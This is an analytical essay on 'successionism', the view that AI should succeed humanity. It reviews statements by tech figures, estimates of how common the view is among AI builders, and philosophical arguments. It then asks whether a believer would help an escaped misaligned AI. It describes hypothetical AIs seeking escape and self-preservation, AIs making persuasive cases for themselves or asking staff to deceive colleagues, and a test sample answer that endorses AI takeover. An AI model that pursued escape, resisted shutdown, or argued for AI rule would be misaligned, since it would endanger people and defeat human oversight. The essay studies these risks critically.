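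A third post bears more directly on whether people might help an AI. *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Musk predicted on 19 October that many people would be "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences", and wrote, "I might be one of them." He didn't define "one-shotted", but as slang it usually means won over or overwhelmed by a single encounter. If he was serious, he was worried that a machine could change his mind, which is different from having already decided to side with it.

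### Guillaume Verdon and the biological substrate

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 that urges the fastest possible development of AI. Its co-founder Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked at Google and now runs a company that designs AI chips, at first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In the movement's founding notes, he and another pseudonymous author declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, which for people is a brain.

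That line expresses indifference, which doesn't necessarily mean hostility. An episode of the SSC Podcast (2024) quotes a Business Insider headline that effective accelerationists "Don't Care If Humans Are Replaced By AI", which is a fair summary. Verdon goes further elsewhere in the notes, where he identifies himself as a post-humanist and argues that intelligence will have to move onto non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. On that view, humans matter as the builders of what comes next, but nobody is required to get rid of them.

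It's harder to judge how serious e/acc is, because so much of it is a joke. "Beff Jezos" plays on the name of Amazon's founder, and "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk. Supporters spread e/acc through memes and put "e/acc" after their names online. (The fan who prompted Musk's bootloader post had "x/acc" after his, apparently as a variation.) Someone who is joking can say something outrageous and then tell anyone who objects that they missed the joke. The joking also attracts people who enjoy annoying AI safety researchers and have no strong opinion about the fate of humanity, so it's hard to infer what any one supporter believes from the label.

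The founding notes are much less playful. They rest on an argument from physics that life and intelligence tend to develop in ways that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. Provocation alone wouldn't have required such an argument, so the notes seem at least partly sincere.

Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023. Since then, he has mostly described the goal as enlarging civilisation, which he measures by the energy it produces and uses. He has also presented e/acc as a cure for pessimism and warned that strict AI rules would concentrate power in a few hands. These positions are easier to defend in public, and they may be what he cared about most all along. But stating them doesn't amount to withdrawing the line about the biological substrate, because a civilisation measured by energy could keep growing after the last human had died.

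### Peter Thiel's pause

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said "I don't know" and began to stammer. Novak writes that this "said it all", and critics often cite the moment as proof that powerful investors don't care whether humanity survives.

But Thiel went on to say that the question had many other questions implicit in it. When Douthat asked him directly whether the human race should survive, he said yes. He said he also wanted radical solutions to human problems, and described the transhumanist ideal of turning the natural body into an immortal one. In a passage Wright quotes, he hoped people could change their "whole body" as well as their hearts and minds. He added that the Christian criticism of transhumanism was that it didn't go far enough, because it left out the soul.

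Wright calls this incoherent, and Thiel's delivery was, but his position is familiar. He wants people to live on in a drastically altered form, which is different from wanting separate machines to inherit the world. This may explain his pause, since someone who hopes to transform humans beyond recognition can't easily say whether "the human race" would have survived the change.

This explanation is not fully reassuring for people who want to stay as they are. It fits the views of those who want transformed humans to take over, a group Torres thinks journalists overlook. But a clip that ends at the stammer omits both the "yes" and the explanation, which encourages viewers to assume the worst reason for the delay.

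### Testing whether they meant it

The most basic evidence of whether someone meant a remark like these is their own wording. Verdon wrote his down, Musk posted his, and Thiel's is on video. Page's survives only in other people's summaries, so nobody can check whether he qualified it or was joking when he called Musk a speciesist.

Precision is also a sign of sincerity, because a person who has thought about a view can usually explain how it works. If Tegmark's summary is accurate, Page had a reason why life must become digital, a forecast of how that would go, and specific fears about what might prevent it. Verdon also gave a detailed argument. Musk's post leaves out what happens to humans, the only detail that would settle what he meant.

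A remark repeated over years is less likely to be a passing joke. Sutton has clearly repeated his views for years. Musk has repeated his forecast since 2014, but he used the word "great" only in the latest of the three posts, whereas he has warned about AI killing people many times. Thiel was interested in defeating death long before he gave awkward answers about it. If Isaacson is right about 2013 and Tegmark about 2015, Page defended much the same position in both years.

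People are also more likely to mean what they say when they risk something by saying it, and none of these four risked much. Verdon was anonymous and gained a following, and the other three are billionaires whom nobody could fire for a strange opinion. Michael Druggan, by contrast, left his job at xAI after defending succession in public. Page may have lost Musk's friendship over the argument, but even that is unclear. Musk told Isaacson that Page refused to see him any more because Musk had personally recruited one of Google's top scientists to OpenAI.

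The speakers' conduct is weaker evidence of their sincerity than one might expect. Page led Google when it bought DeepMind, Thiel was DeepMind's first major investor, and Verdon and Musk both run companies that work on AI. Successionists might do all of this, but so might people who expected to make money or cure diseases. Some details are more informative. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders insisted that Google accept a ban on military uses and independent oversight of its most advanced AI. Google's agreement to the ban fits the fear of a military takeover that Tegmark attributes to Page, but its agreement to the oversight is hard to reconcile with a wish to leave digital minds unrestrained. Musk has paid for safety research and founded Neuralink, a brain-implant company, which he described in court as a way to achieve "AI-human symbiosis". A person content to see machines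 replace people would have little reason to do either.

Page probably believed that digital life was a desirable next step, and Verdon probably meant what he wrote about biology, even when he was joking. Thiel's remark is good evidence that he is a transhumanist, but poor evidence that he wants AI to succeed humanity. Musk is the hardest to place, but his post looks more like a cheerful description of something he has long expected and feared than a sign that he now welcomes it. The largest remaining doubt is whether Page said that human extinction would be fine, which he could settle in a single interview.

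## How common are these views among people who build AI?

No survey of AI developers appears to have asked whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. Existing estimates come from people recalling private conversations, mostly in and around the big labs. They suggest that probably a few per cent would accept it, and 3% of a lab with 3,000 staff would be 90 people.

### Andrew Critch's estimate

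The most specific figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley who has worked on the dangers of AI for over a decade. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem to feel "okay with causing human extinction" in the service of other goals. He based this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

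Suppose Critch spoke to 300 people and 15 of them said this. If the 300 had been a random sample of AI developers, the true share would probably lie between about 3% and 8%. Critch sensibly gave a wider range, because his colleagues weren't a random sample. He is known for worrying about extinction, so he is likely to hear from people with strong opinions about it. He is also more likely to remember a colleague who thought humanity should come to an end than colleagues who changed the subject.

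Critch's definition of successionism is also broad. He includes people who see AIs as humanity's children, people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, and people who think our species is too harmful to keep. But he also includes people who are just selfish or short-sighted, and compares them to tobacco and oil executives. Someone who ignores the risk of extinction to make money may not want AI to succeed humanity. Some of Critch's 1–10% might therefore have no view on who should run the future, because they care too little about it.

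In the same post, Critch also expects 1–10% of all humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people, until they too are dead and AI has replaced them. This is easy to confuse with the post's first figure, but it is a forecast about the public and isn't based on a count.

A reader commenting on Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) gave a slightly different figure, saying that "5-10%" of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AGI to supplant us. The number isn't in Alexander's essay, and the commenter didn't give a source. The essay came out almost nine months before Critch's post, so the commenter probably wasn't quoting that post. Critch may have given similar figures earlier, in conversation or on social media. If the commenter was repeating those, both ranges are Critch's estimate and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

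### What other people have heard

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for the company, mentioned in the New Yorker that he kept hearing at AI conferences the "crazy" idea that having children makes people too committed to the human species. For an essay on the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", David A. Price later asked him how common such views are. According to the extracts on Slashdot, Lanier told him they were staples of conversation when AI researchers met at dinners and parties.

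However, Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes Lanier as saying that the number of people who believe it "is small", but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". These remarks are compatible if many researchers enjoy discussing an idea that only a few of them hold. Someone who argues for human extinction at dinner may be trying out a philosophical position, and most of the other guests may disagree.

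Others also describe the believers as few but prominent. Price called the view a "niche position in the AI world". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that most people don't ask why humans are worth protecting, but that some top AI researchers and executives do. The view may seem more concentrated among prominent people than it is, because journalists seek out Turing Award winners and billionaires and rarely ask junior engineers about humanity's future.

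Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* is the main dissent. It calls such views "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley" but gives no count. Part of the disagreement is over whom to include. Its category covers people who aren't bothered by "posthuman" beings replacing our species, which could include many transhumanists who hope to become posthuman themselves.

Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) is probably the most useful recent account, because it separates successionism from handover. Teslo had overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but didn't think this view was common and wrote that most people wanted humanity to survive. However, Teslo found the hope that a benevolent AI would take charge and look after everyone "alarmingly common", including among people who devote their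 careers to keeping humanity alive.

One employee of a big lab told Teslo that permanent rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he couldn't see an alternative once superintelligence existed. He most feared that everyone might die. A careless interviewer could easily record only that he accepts AI taking over. He accepts it to avoid a worse outcome, so it would be wrong to call him a successionist.

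Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks, a short time to learn what its engineers think. The essay also says that Elon Musk seems to have made peace with extinction, but it cites the bootloader post, which was probably a joke about a name. Observers could presumably misread a stranger's remark at a party in the same way.

### The symposium in New York

Sigal Samuel reached a more alarming conclusion in Vox, writing that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Much of Samuel's evidence came from Daniel Faggella's September 2025 symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy attended. The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly. The lab researcher made his cheerful remark about human extinction afterwards, when a couple of dozen attendees went for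 drinks.

Some lab employees came, which shows that they were interested, or at least curious. Their attendance can't show how common the view is at their companies, because the event was by invitation and its subject was the worthy successor. Faggella's San Francisco event in June 2025 has the same weakness as a sample, since people who attend an evening event about humanity's replacement are more likely than their colleagues to favour it.

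Even in New York, the guests disagreed. Some were transhumanists, and not all called themselves successionists. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, successionism's best-known organiser, thanked Carson for his courage and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella was presumably joking, but he evidently didn't think most audiences would agree with him.

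To attend, Samuel had to agree not to name anyone except the keynote speakers. Anonymity probably made the guests more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out how senior the lab researcher was or asking him whether he meant it. He said he was okay with it "on the cosmic level", which leaves open how he would feel if it affected his own family.

Because the view is taboo, some people who hold it will hide it from colleagues and pollsters, so estimates could be too low. But a taboo can also make an opinion fun to express among sympathetic strangers, and then more people will say it than believe it. Critch, Lanier, Samuel and Teslo also move in overlapping circles and may have met some of the same people, so their four reports of a few believers each could easily describe one small group.

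### What surveys have asked instead

The closest thing to a census is a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to Gizmodo, 2,778 scientists who had published peer-reviewed AI research took part. Half of those who answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

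A safety researcher who dreads extinction and a successionist who looks forward to it could both answer 30% to that question. The survey also found that about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Most of them presumably had cures and prosperity in mind, but a successionist could give the same answer while counting humanity's replacement as a good outcome.

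AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and only around one in seven replied. A former president of the main American association for AI research declined because of how the survey framed its questions. A questionnaire about whether humanity should be replaced would probably put off even more people, and those who finished it would not be typical of the field.

More recent surveys have the same gap. In one reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of AI researchers thought their field would inevitably produce AGI, while 24% disagreed. This is another forecast, and it doesn't show whether the 51% were pleased about the prospect.

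Most polls on similar questions have surveyed the public. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, in which 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction possible without ranking AI as important. "Don't care" is a harsh reading of this, since people may worry more about rent or feel that nothing they do will make a difference. If so many voters can expect extinction and carry on as usual, a lab employee who seems indifferent to the subject isn't necessarily in favour of extinction either.

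A better survey would need to define replacement precisely. *Unpicking Extinction* points out that people's judgements depend on whether humanity leaves a successor, when it dies out, and how the last generations live and die. Alexander's answer also depends on the details, and his essay describes two possible futures. In the optimistic one, humans and AIs live together peacefully, some of them merge, and eventually the machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He could call the actual future "basically fine" or "catastrophic" depending on which of these it was closer to, and he would be most willing to accept successors that didn't replace us by force.

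If researchers asked only whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, some people would say yes while imagining a gentle decline over thousands of years. To find people who might help a misaligned AI, researchers would need to ask about an AI that kills or overpowers people alive today against their will, and far fewer would probably say yes to that.

Rare opinions are also hard to measure because some people choose an answer by mistake or as a joke. If 2% of researchers held the view and 3% of the rest chose it for one of those reasons, about 5% would appear to be successionists, but more than half of them would not hold the view.

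### Why builders might come to believe it

After Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and posted about it online, millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the result as a panic, in which lawmakers and investors asked why companies were racing to build a technology that its own builders thought could destroy everyone. The builders have faced that question for years, and Jan Kulveit thinks successionism is one way they answer it.

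In a 2025 essay, Kulveit asks why successionism would spread, leaving aside whether it is true. He begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who work on advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Many are sad that machines may soon outdo them at the work they are proudest of. They don't want to dwell on extinction or end up on the losing side of history, and they grew up believing that technology generally makes life better.

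Kulveit argues that people try out combinations of existing ideas, such as that humans are cruel, that AIs deserve moral concern and that progress can't be stopped, and that they remember and pass on the combinations that relieve the discomfort. In his view, successionism relieves nearly all of it at once, because if AI is our rightful heir, the engineer building it is a hero and the end of humanity is a happy ending. He adds that chatbots may help spread softer versions by claiming to be conscious or talking about a partnership between humans and AI.

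Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among people socially close to AGI development, and to grow as AGI gets nearer. If he is right, successionists should be more common inside frontier labs than in university departments, and more common now than five years ago. A survey could check both predictions, but nobody seems to have run one.

Kulveit calls successionism a "less common" solution, which fits what Lanier and Teslo heard. Builders have easier ways to feel better and keep their jobs without giving up on humanity, such as deciding that the risk is low, that it's better for responsible people to build AGI first, or that they have to work at a lab to make AI safe.

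Some of Kulveit's readers objected that a similar story could explain away almost any belief. For example, people who fear AI might enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret, but they could still be right about the danger. Kulveit replied that successionism has almost no support among philosophers, and that in subjects as hard as ethics, people can find profound-sounding reasons for whatever they already want to believe. His reply makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. The explanation also fits Hans Moravec poorly, because he published his case for succession in 1988, when no AI was close to threatening anyone. It seems to better fit a lab employee who discovered the idea after taking the job.

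That employee might not hold the belief deeply, but even a clever objection is unlikely to change their mind, because giving up the belief would mean feeling guilty about work again. An employee who left the industry, or became convinced that the risk was small, would need it much less. The belief might also weaken if the danger became immediate, since it was comforting partly because extinction seemed remote.

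## Does believing in succession commit someone to helping a misaligned AI?

A lab employee who took up successionism to feel better about work might still reason from it when an escaped AI asks for a password. In full, the reasoning would have six steps:

1. Moral worth doesn't depend on biology.
2. Future AIs will have more of whatever gives a being moral worth than humans have.
3. So favouring humans over them is speciesist.
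4. So it would be acceptable, or even good, for AIs to replace humanity.
5. So people should not resist replacement.
6. So people should help an AI that is trying to bring it about.

Many people who fear AI accept that moral worth doesn't depend on biology but reject the rest of the case for succession. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who expect the worst are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds, and don't mind that these minds would run on silicon. The fullest academic defence of replacing humanity with AI contains no argument for helping an AI take over.

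### Shiller's argument for replacement

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings that live significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness. He also assumes that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy, so the new beings could be wise, caring and permanently healthy.

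He then defends his Future Beneficence Principle, which says that people should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who comes to exist. Shiller begins with the common belief that it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own gain. The policies that heat it also affect who has children and when, so the people in the hotter world would not have existed without them. If their lives are worth living, none of them can complain of being worse off. If the policies are wrong anyway, our duty must concern how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller can't find a good reason why such a duty would forbid lowering their wellbeing but not favour raising it.

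Shiller adds a principle from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life. He concludes that if the best possible children are artificial, people should have those instead and give them the land and energy that humans would have used.

Shiller considers three objections. Some philosophers think imperfection gives life its depth. He replies that designers could include whichever imperfections improve a life, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by chance. Others would prefer to perfect humans through medicine, but he thinks starting from scratch would probably be easier, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. Still others value humans for adding to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could vary far more than people do, and that a few small human communities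 could remain.

Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019) objects that humans have been making themselves partly artificial since they invented language and writing. That makes Shiller's distinction between natural and artificial less clear, but writing changed how people lived without replacing them.

The conditions Shiller attaches matter more here. He says his proposal doesn't justify forcing the change on living people or involve anyone's suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial offspring for company, and would still let people have natural children if they chose. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty. He also suggests that sceptics could read the argument as a reductio, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that one of the assumptions is false.

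Shiller also assumes that people choose what their successors are like, which isn't true of a misaligned AI. The employee could agree with all of Shiller's paper and find no reason in it to hand over a password.

### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

According to *Science and Speciesism*, Peter Singer took the word "speciesism" from Richard Ryder and drew on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick held that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the universe". Richard Sutton uses the same phrase when he explains why people should welcome succession.

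The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this standpoint was a mistake. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* quotes his description of a lecture in which he argued that comparing special concern for humans to racism involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". On this view, humans who put one another first aren't ignoring a more impartial ranking, because none exists. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts his view that if hostile aliens attacked, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

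Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against several critics, including Savulescu, who complains that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. A racist could also ask Williams's question, so it doesn't by itself distinguish loyalty from bigotry. It is reasonable to resist the aliens because they are attacking.

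Carlsmith makes a similar point in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who accuses people worried about AI of "othering" it, or fearing it because it is different. Hanson expects developers to design AIs for roughly human roles, and expects the law to restrain them as it restrains people. He also thinks the values of future humans will drift far from ours even without AI. If he is right, people who fear future AIs more than future humans are just favoring their own group. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs doing human jobs will have human-like values, and doubts that the law would still protect people if AIs held most of the hard power. He gives the example of Bob, who likes to murder people. Fearing Bob gaining power isn't prejudice, because the fear is about what he would do. The employee can likewise refuse to help an escaped AI because of what it would do, regardless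 of what it is made of.

Someone who agrees that it is speciesist to favor the human species can still object to its extinction. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett calls it speciesist to value the survival of the species beyond the lives and preferences of the people in it, but he still thinks extinction through AI would be bad, mainly because everyone alive would die. He doesn't consider this far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades, though many readers will disagree because they would lose those decades of life.

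Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, defends partiality itself. If parents save their own child from a burning building rather than two strangers, he doesn't think they are biased, because the child shares so much of their history, values and daily life. He scores an outcome as

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of each being i, and c(i) is the share it carries of a person's or community's "pattern", which includes memories, relationships and ways of life. If c is 1 for every being, the formula becomes utilitarianism, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally and favours replacing people with happier beings. Hendrycks instead divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among all the beings that carry it, so making more copies doesn't increase the total.

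Suppose a billion humans have a wellbeing of 10 each and together carry the whole pattern. The utilitarian total is 10 billion, and Hendrycks's score is 10. If a hundred trillion AIs replace them, with a wellbeing of 0.1 each and half the pattern, the utilitarian total rises to 10 trillion, while Hendrycks's score falls to 0.05.

Hendrycks concludes that his approach prevents replacement, but that depends on the numbers used. If the same AIs had a wellbeing of 100 each, their score would rise to 50 and his formula would favour them over humans. The formula rules out replacement by a vast population of barely contented strangers, but successionists usually imagine much happier successors.

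In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, Hoel avoids such calculations by treating it as a moral axiom that the future should stay recognisably human. No calculation can overturn an axiom, but a successionist doesn't have to accept this one.

### A better world and a wrong done to people

A world full of happier beings could be better and still be wrong to bring about. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) points out that traditional utilitarianism would justify killing everyone and replacing them with beings who have greater wellbeing. Knutsson uses this point to defend negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, against critics who say it would justify destroying the world. Many people would instead take it as a reason to doubt both theories.

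In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out their people. He believes basic rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that aliens who want to kill humanity are "not as superior to us as they think".

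One of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten, a utilitarian, replied that people's intuitions about invaders come from repeated conflicts, where fighting back usually deters the next attacker, but that replacement by AI would happen only once. The reader imagined a million people facing extermination, whose only hope was a weapon that would kill 10 million others and give them a 10% chance of escape. The reader thought they shouldn't use it if the situation would never recur. Other readers answered that people who predictably surrender invite invasion, and that anyone who always gives in to prevent a greater harm is easy to blackmail.

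That answer seems right for an AI that can study people before it acts, because it would have more reason to escape if it expected staff to give in afterwards. The weapon example also doesn't fit the employee, who can refuse to share a password without killing bystanders.

Thinking it permissible for AI to replace humanity also doesn't commit someone to helping it happen. If replacement is merely acceptable, stopping it may be acceptable too. A homeowner who is willing to sell has no duty to let in a squatter. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer in succession, still expects machines to surpass humans at almost everything that matters, but calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a non sequitur. Lavazza and Vilaça are open to artificial successors with human-like ways of thinking, but in a future where the Earth has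 become uninhabitable for people. Someone who agreed with them would have no reason to help an AI push aside people who still live here.

Strict utilitarians believe that people ought to do whatever has the best results, so those who think succession would be best are committed to helping bring it about. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians who think AIs have moral standing might unleash rogue AIs to stop humans from permanently locking in control of the future. This is probably the most direct route from a successionist belief to active help.

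Even so, a utilitarian has to ask whether this AI would produce a better future than the alternatives. Barnett, who finds utilitarianism compelling, doesn't think it clearly favours either aligned or unaligned AIs. He tentatively concludes that, on a utilitarian view, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. If neither future is clearly better, that is a poor reason to put eight billion people at risk by helping a misaligned AI.

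The employee can also wait. Refusing today still allows a handover later, once people have had time to examine the AI, whereas a takeover may be irreversible. Waiting has a downside only if humans are about to make their control permanent, and a single refusal is unlikely to cause that.

### Why "it's misaligned" may not persuade a successionist

An AI can be misaligned without having bad goals. Successionists who think people have no right to choose an AI's goals won't see disobedience as a fault, much as an opponent of conscription doesn't think less of a deserter. They might even be glad if an AI escaped.

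Barnett gives several reasons not to assume that a misaligned AI's goals are worthless. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so an AI that doesn't share human preferences may still pick up human ideas about what is valuable. Barnett also doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier in itself than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, and a conscious AI might enjoy making one. He adds that aligned AIs would serve ordinary human wants, such as eating meat and getting richer, and these don't reliably make the world happier either.

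Barnett also quotes a less hopeful view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people sympathise with AIs because they picture them as children. Christiano says it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

The employee might still have a fair complaint on the AI's behalf. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that developers who create AIs that merit moral consideration will find it extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. But an AI can deserve decent treatment without deserving power, just as the law protects prisoners from torture without giving them control of the prison.

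Anyone trying to dissuade the employee should therefore focus less on the AI's disobedience than on what it is likely to do to people. A successionist who accepts an AI choosing its own goals may still strongly object if it plans to kill people around them.

### Why an AI's case for itself is weak evidence

An AI that needs help has a reason to seem conscious, wise or kind whether or not it is. Suppose the employee thinks one escaped AI in ten would be a worthy successor. Suppose also that a worthy AI would make a moving case for itself 90% of the time and an unworthy one 80% of the time, with the rates so close because both learned from human writing. After hearing a moving case, the employee should raise their estimate that this AI is worthy from 10% to only about 11%.

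The content of the request may be better evidence. Suppose a worthy AI would ask the employee to deceive colleagues 10% of the time, and an unworthy one 80% of the time. Such a request should then lower the chance that the AI is worthy from 10% to between 1% and 2%. A worthy AI might ask for deception more often than assumed here, because it might have no honest way out if its developers were mistreating it. But the employee would need some independent reason to think so, such as records of how the AI behaved when it had nothing to gain.

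An AI could also make the argument from speciesism. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written rules for their behaviour, includes a sample question about whether it would be bad for superintelligent AI to take control of human affairs. In the sample bad answer, the model claims that AI would govern far better and dismisses people's attachment to human control as "anthropocentric prejudice". A successionist who got that answer from an escaped AI could easily think the AI wise because it shared their opinion.

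### Three requests for help

Suppose three escaped systems each ask the employee for the same password. The Calculator has no inner life, and its only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, using whatever materials it can find. The Pleader seems conscious and begs not to be shut down. The Sage says it is wiser than any human and should decide the future.

A conditional successionist would refuse to help the Calculator, because it meets no plausible standard for a successor. The Calculator would produce a future much like Alexander's pessimistic one, with digits in place of paperclips. Someone who believes that satisfying any preference is good, even an unconscious one, might give the Calculator's goal a little weight, but would have to weigh it against the preferences of everyone alive.

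Unconditional successionism doesn't give anyone a reason to help the Calculator either. It holds that whichever intelligence prevails deserves to, so nobody can tell who deserves to win until the contest is over, and if humans win, they deserved it. Believing that the winner of an election should take office likewise gives no one a reason to vote for a particular candidate. But unconditional successionists also can't object that the Calculator is unworthy, so a bribe, a threat or a wish to join the winning side might be enough to get them to help it.

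People who favor human extinction may have a stronger principled reason to help the Calculator than successionists do. Another of Alexander's readers argued that humanity should consider making itself extinct if human life contains more suffering than pleasure, or if people do more harm than good to animals and nature. Someone who holds that view might see the Calculator's inability to suffer as an advantage. A third reader replied that humans are the only species with a reasonable hope of reducing the suffering in nature, and that extinction would end that hope.

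Many people who reject succession would want to help the Pleader out of ordinary compassion. Conditional successionists who cared only about consciousness might also see it as a possible successor. Those who follow Faggella should refuse, since he wants a successor to generate new kinds of value as well as be conscious, and wants international governance in place first. Unconditional successionists should be unmoved, because begging for help isn't a sign that an AI is about to prevail.

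Compassion for the Pleader doesn't require setting it free. The employee could ask the lab to stop the system but keep its weights and memories, so that people could run it again if they decided stopping it was wrong. Whether other copies exist also matters. Hendrycks compares shutting down 999 of a thousand identical AIs to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. The comparison weakens as a copy forms its own memories, and an escaped system would probably have some.

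The Sage is the hardest case for conditional successionists because they have already said they would step aside for a wiser mind. People who hope to hand over to a benevolent AI might find the Sage just as tempting. Some might go further. Chin and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, that reportedly centred on worshipping an AI "Godhead". But they also observe that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Those successionists would want to know how the Sage planned to treat the rest of humanity.

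The Sage already does badly by Alexander's standard, because it is seeking a stolen password to rule people without their consent. Speaking of Research similarly argues that if humans can think of a rule against interfering with less developed civilisations, an advanced and more moral alien species should reach the same conclusion.

Conditional successionists who took their own standard seriously would ask the Sage to make its case openly to people who could examine it. The Sage might answer that its developers would delete it before anyone listened. That could be true, but an unworthy AI would have good reason to say the same thing.

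## How well do stated beliefs predict what people do?

A successionist whose principles clearly favoured helping the Sage might still refuse to do it. Over about ninety years of research, psychologists have found that opinions predict actions moderately well on average, and much better when the opinion is about the particular act. None of their main studies involved people who want AI to replace humanity, so applying the results to the lab employee takes some guesswork.

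### LaPiere's hotels

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, and he secretly noted how hotels, restaurants and campsites treated his companions. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) reports that the group visited 250 places and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

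The study had serious flaws, and *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) points out several of them. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. A clerk who disliked Chinese people might still have served them for the money or to avoid a scene, and the couple had a white man with them. Nearly half the places never replied to the letter. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) describes the study as relatively robust but impossible to replicate today, so these doubts can't be settled by repeating it.

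Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that people misread LaPiere when they cite him as proof that attitudes don't affect behaviour. LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he worried that questionnaires might not measure it. If they don't, a poll of lab employees could raise false alarms about someone who calls humanity expendable but would be horrified if an AI really escaped, and could miss someone who ticks "I would never help" but would give in to a polite and plausible request.

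Later researchers measured the gap with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing people's opinions doesn't help to predict what they do, and at 1 it predicts their behaviour perfectly. In 1937, the psychologist Stephen Corey compared attitudes towards cheating with an objective measure of behaviour and found a correlation of only 0.02. In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies on subjects ranging from race to breastfeeding. Armitage and Christian report that the average correlation was about 0.15 and that few were above 0.30. Wicker concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to actions than closely related to them.

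Critics replied that Wicker had relied mainly on artificial laboratory experiments. Frymier and Nadler give the example of voting, where people's opinions of the candidates predict their votes well. Psychologists then began to ask when attitudes predict behaviour, and the average correlations they found rose. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, found an average of 0.52 across 128 groups totalling 4,598 participants.

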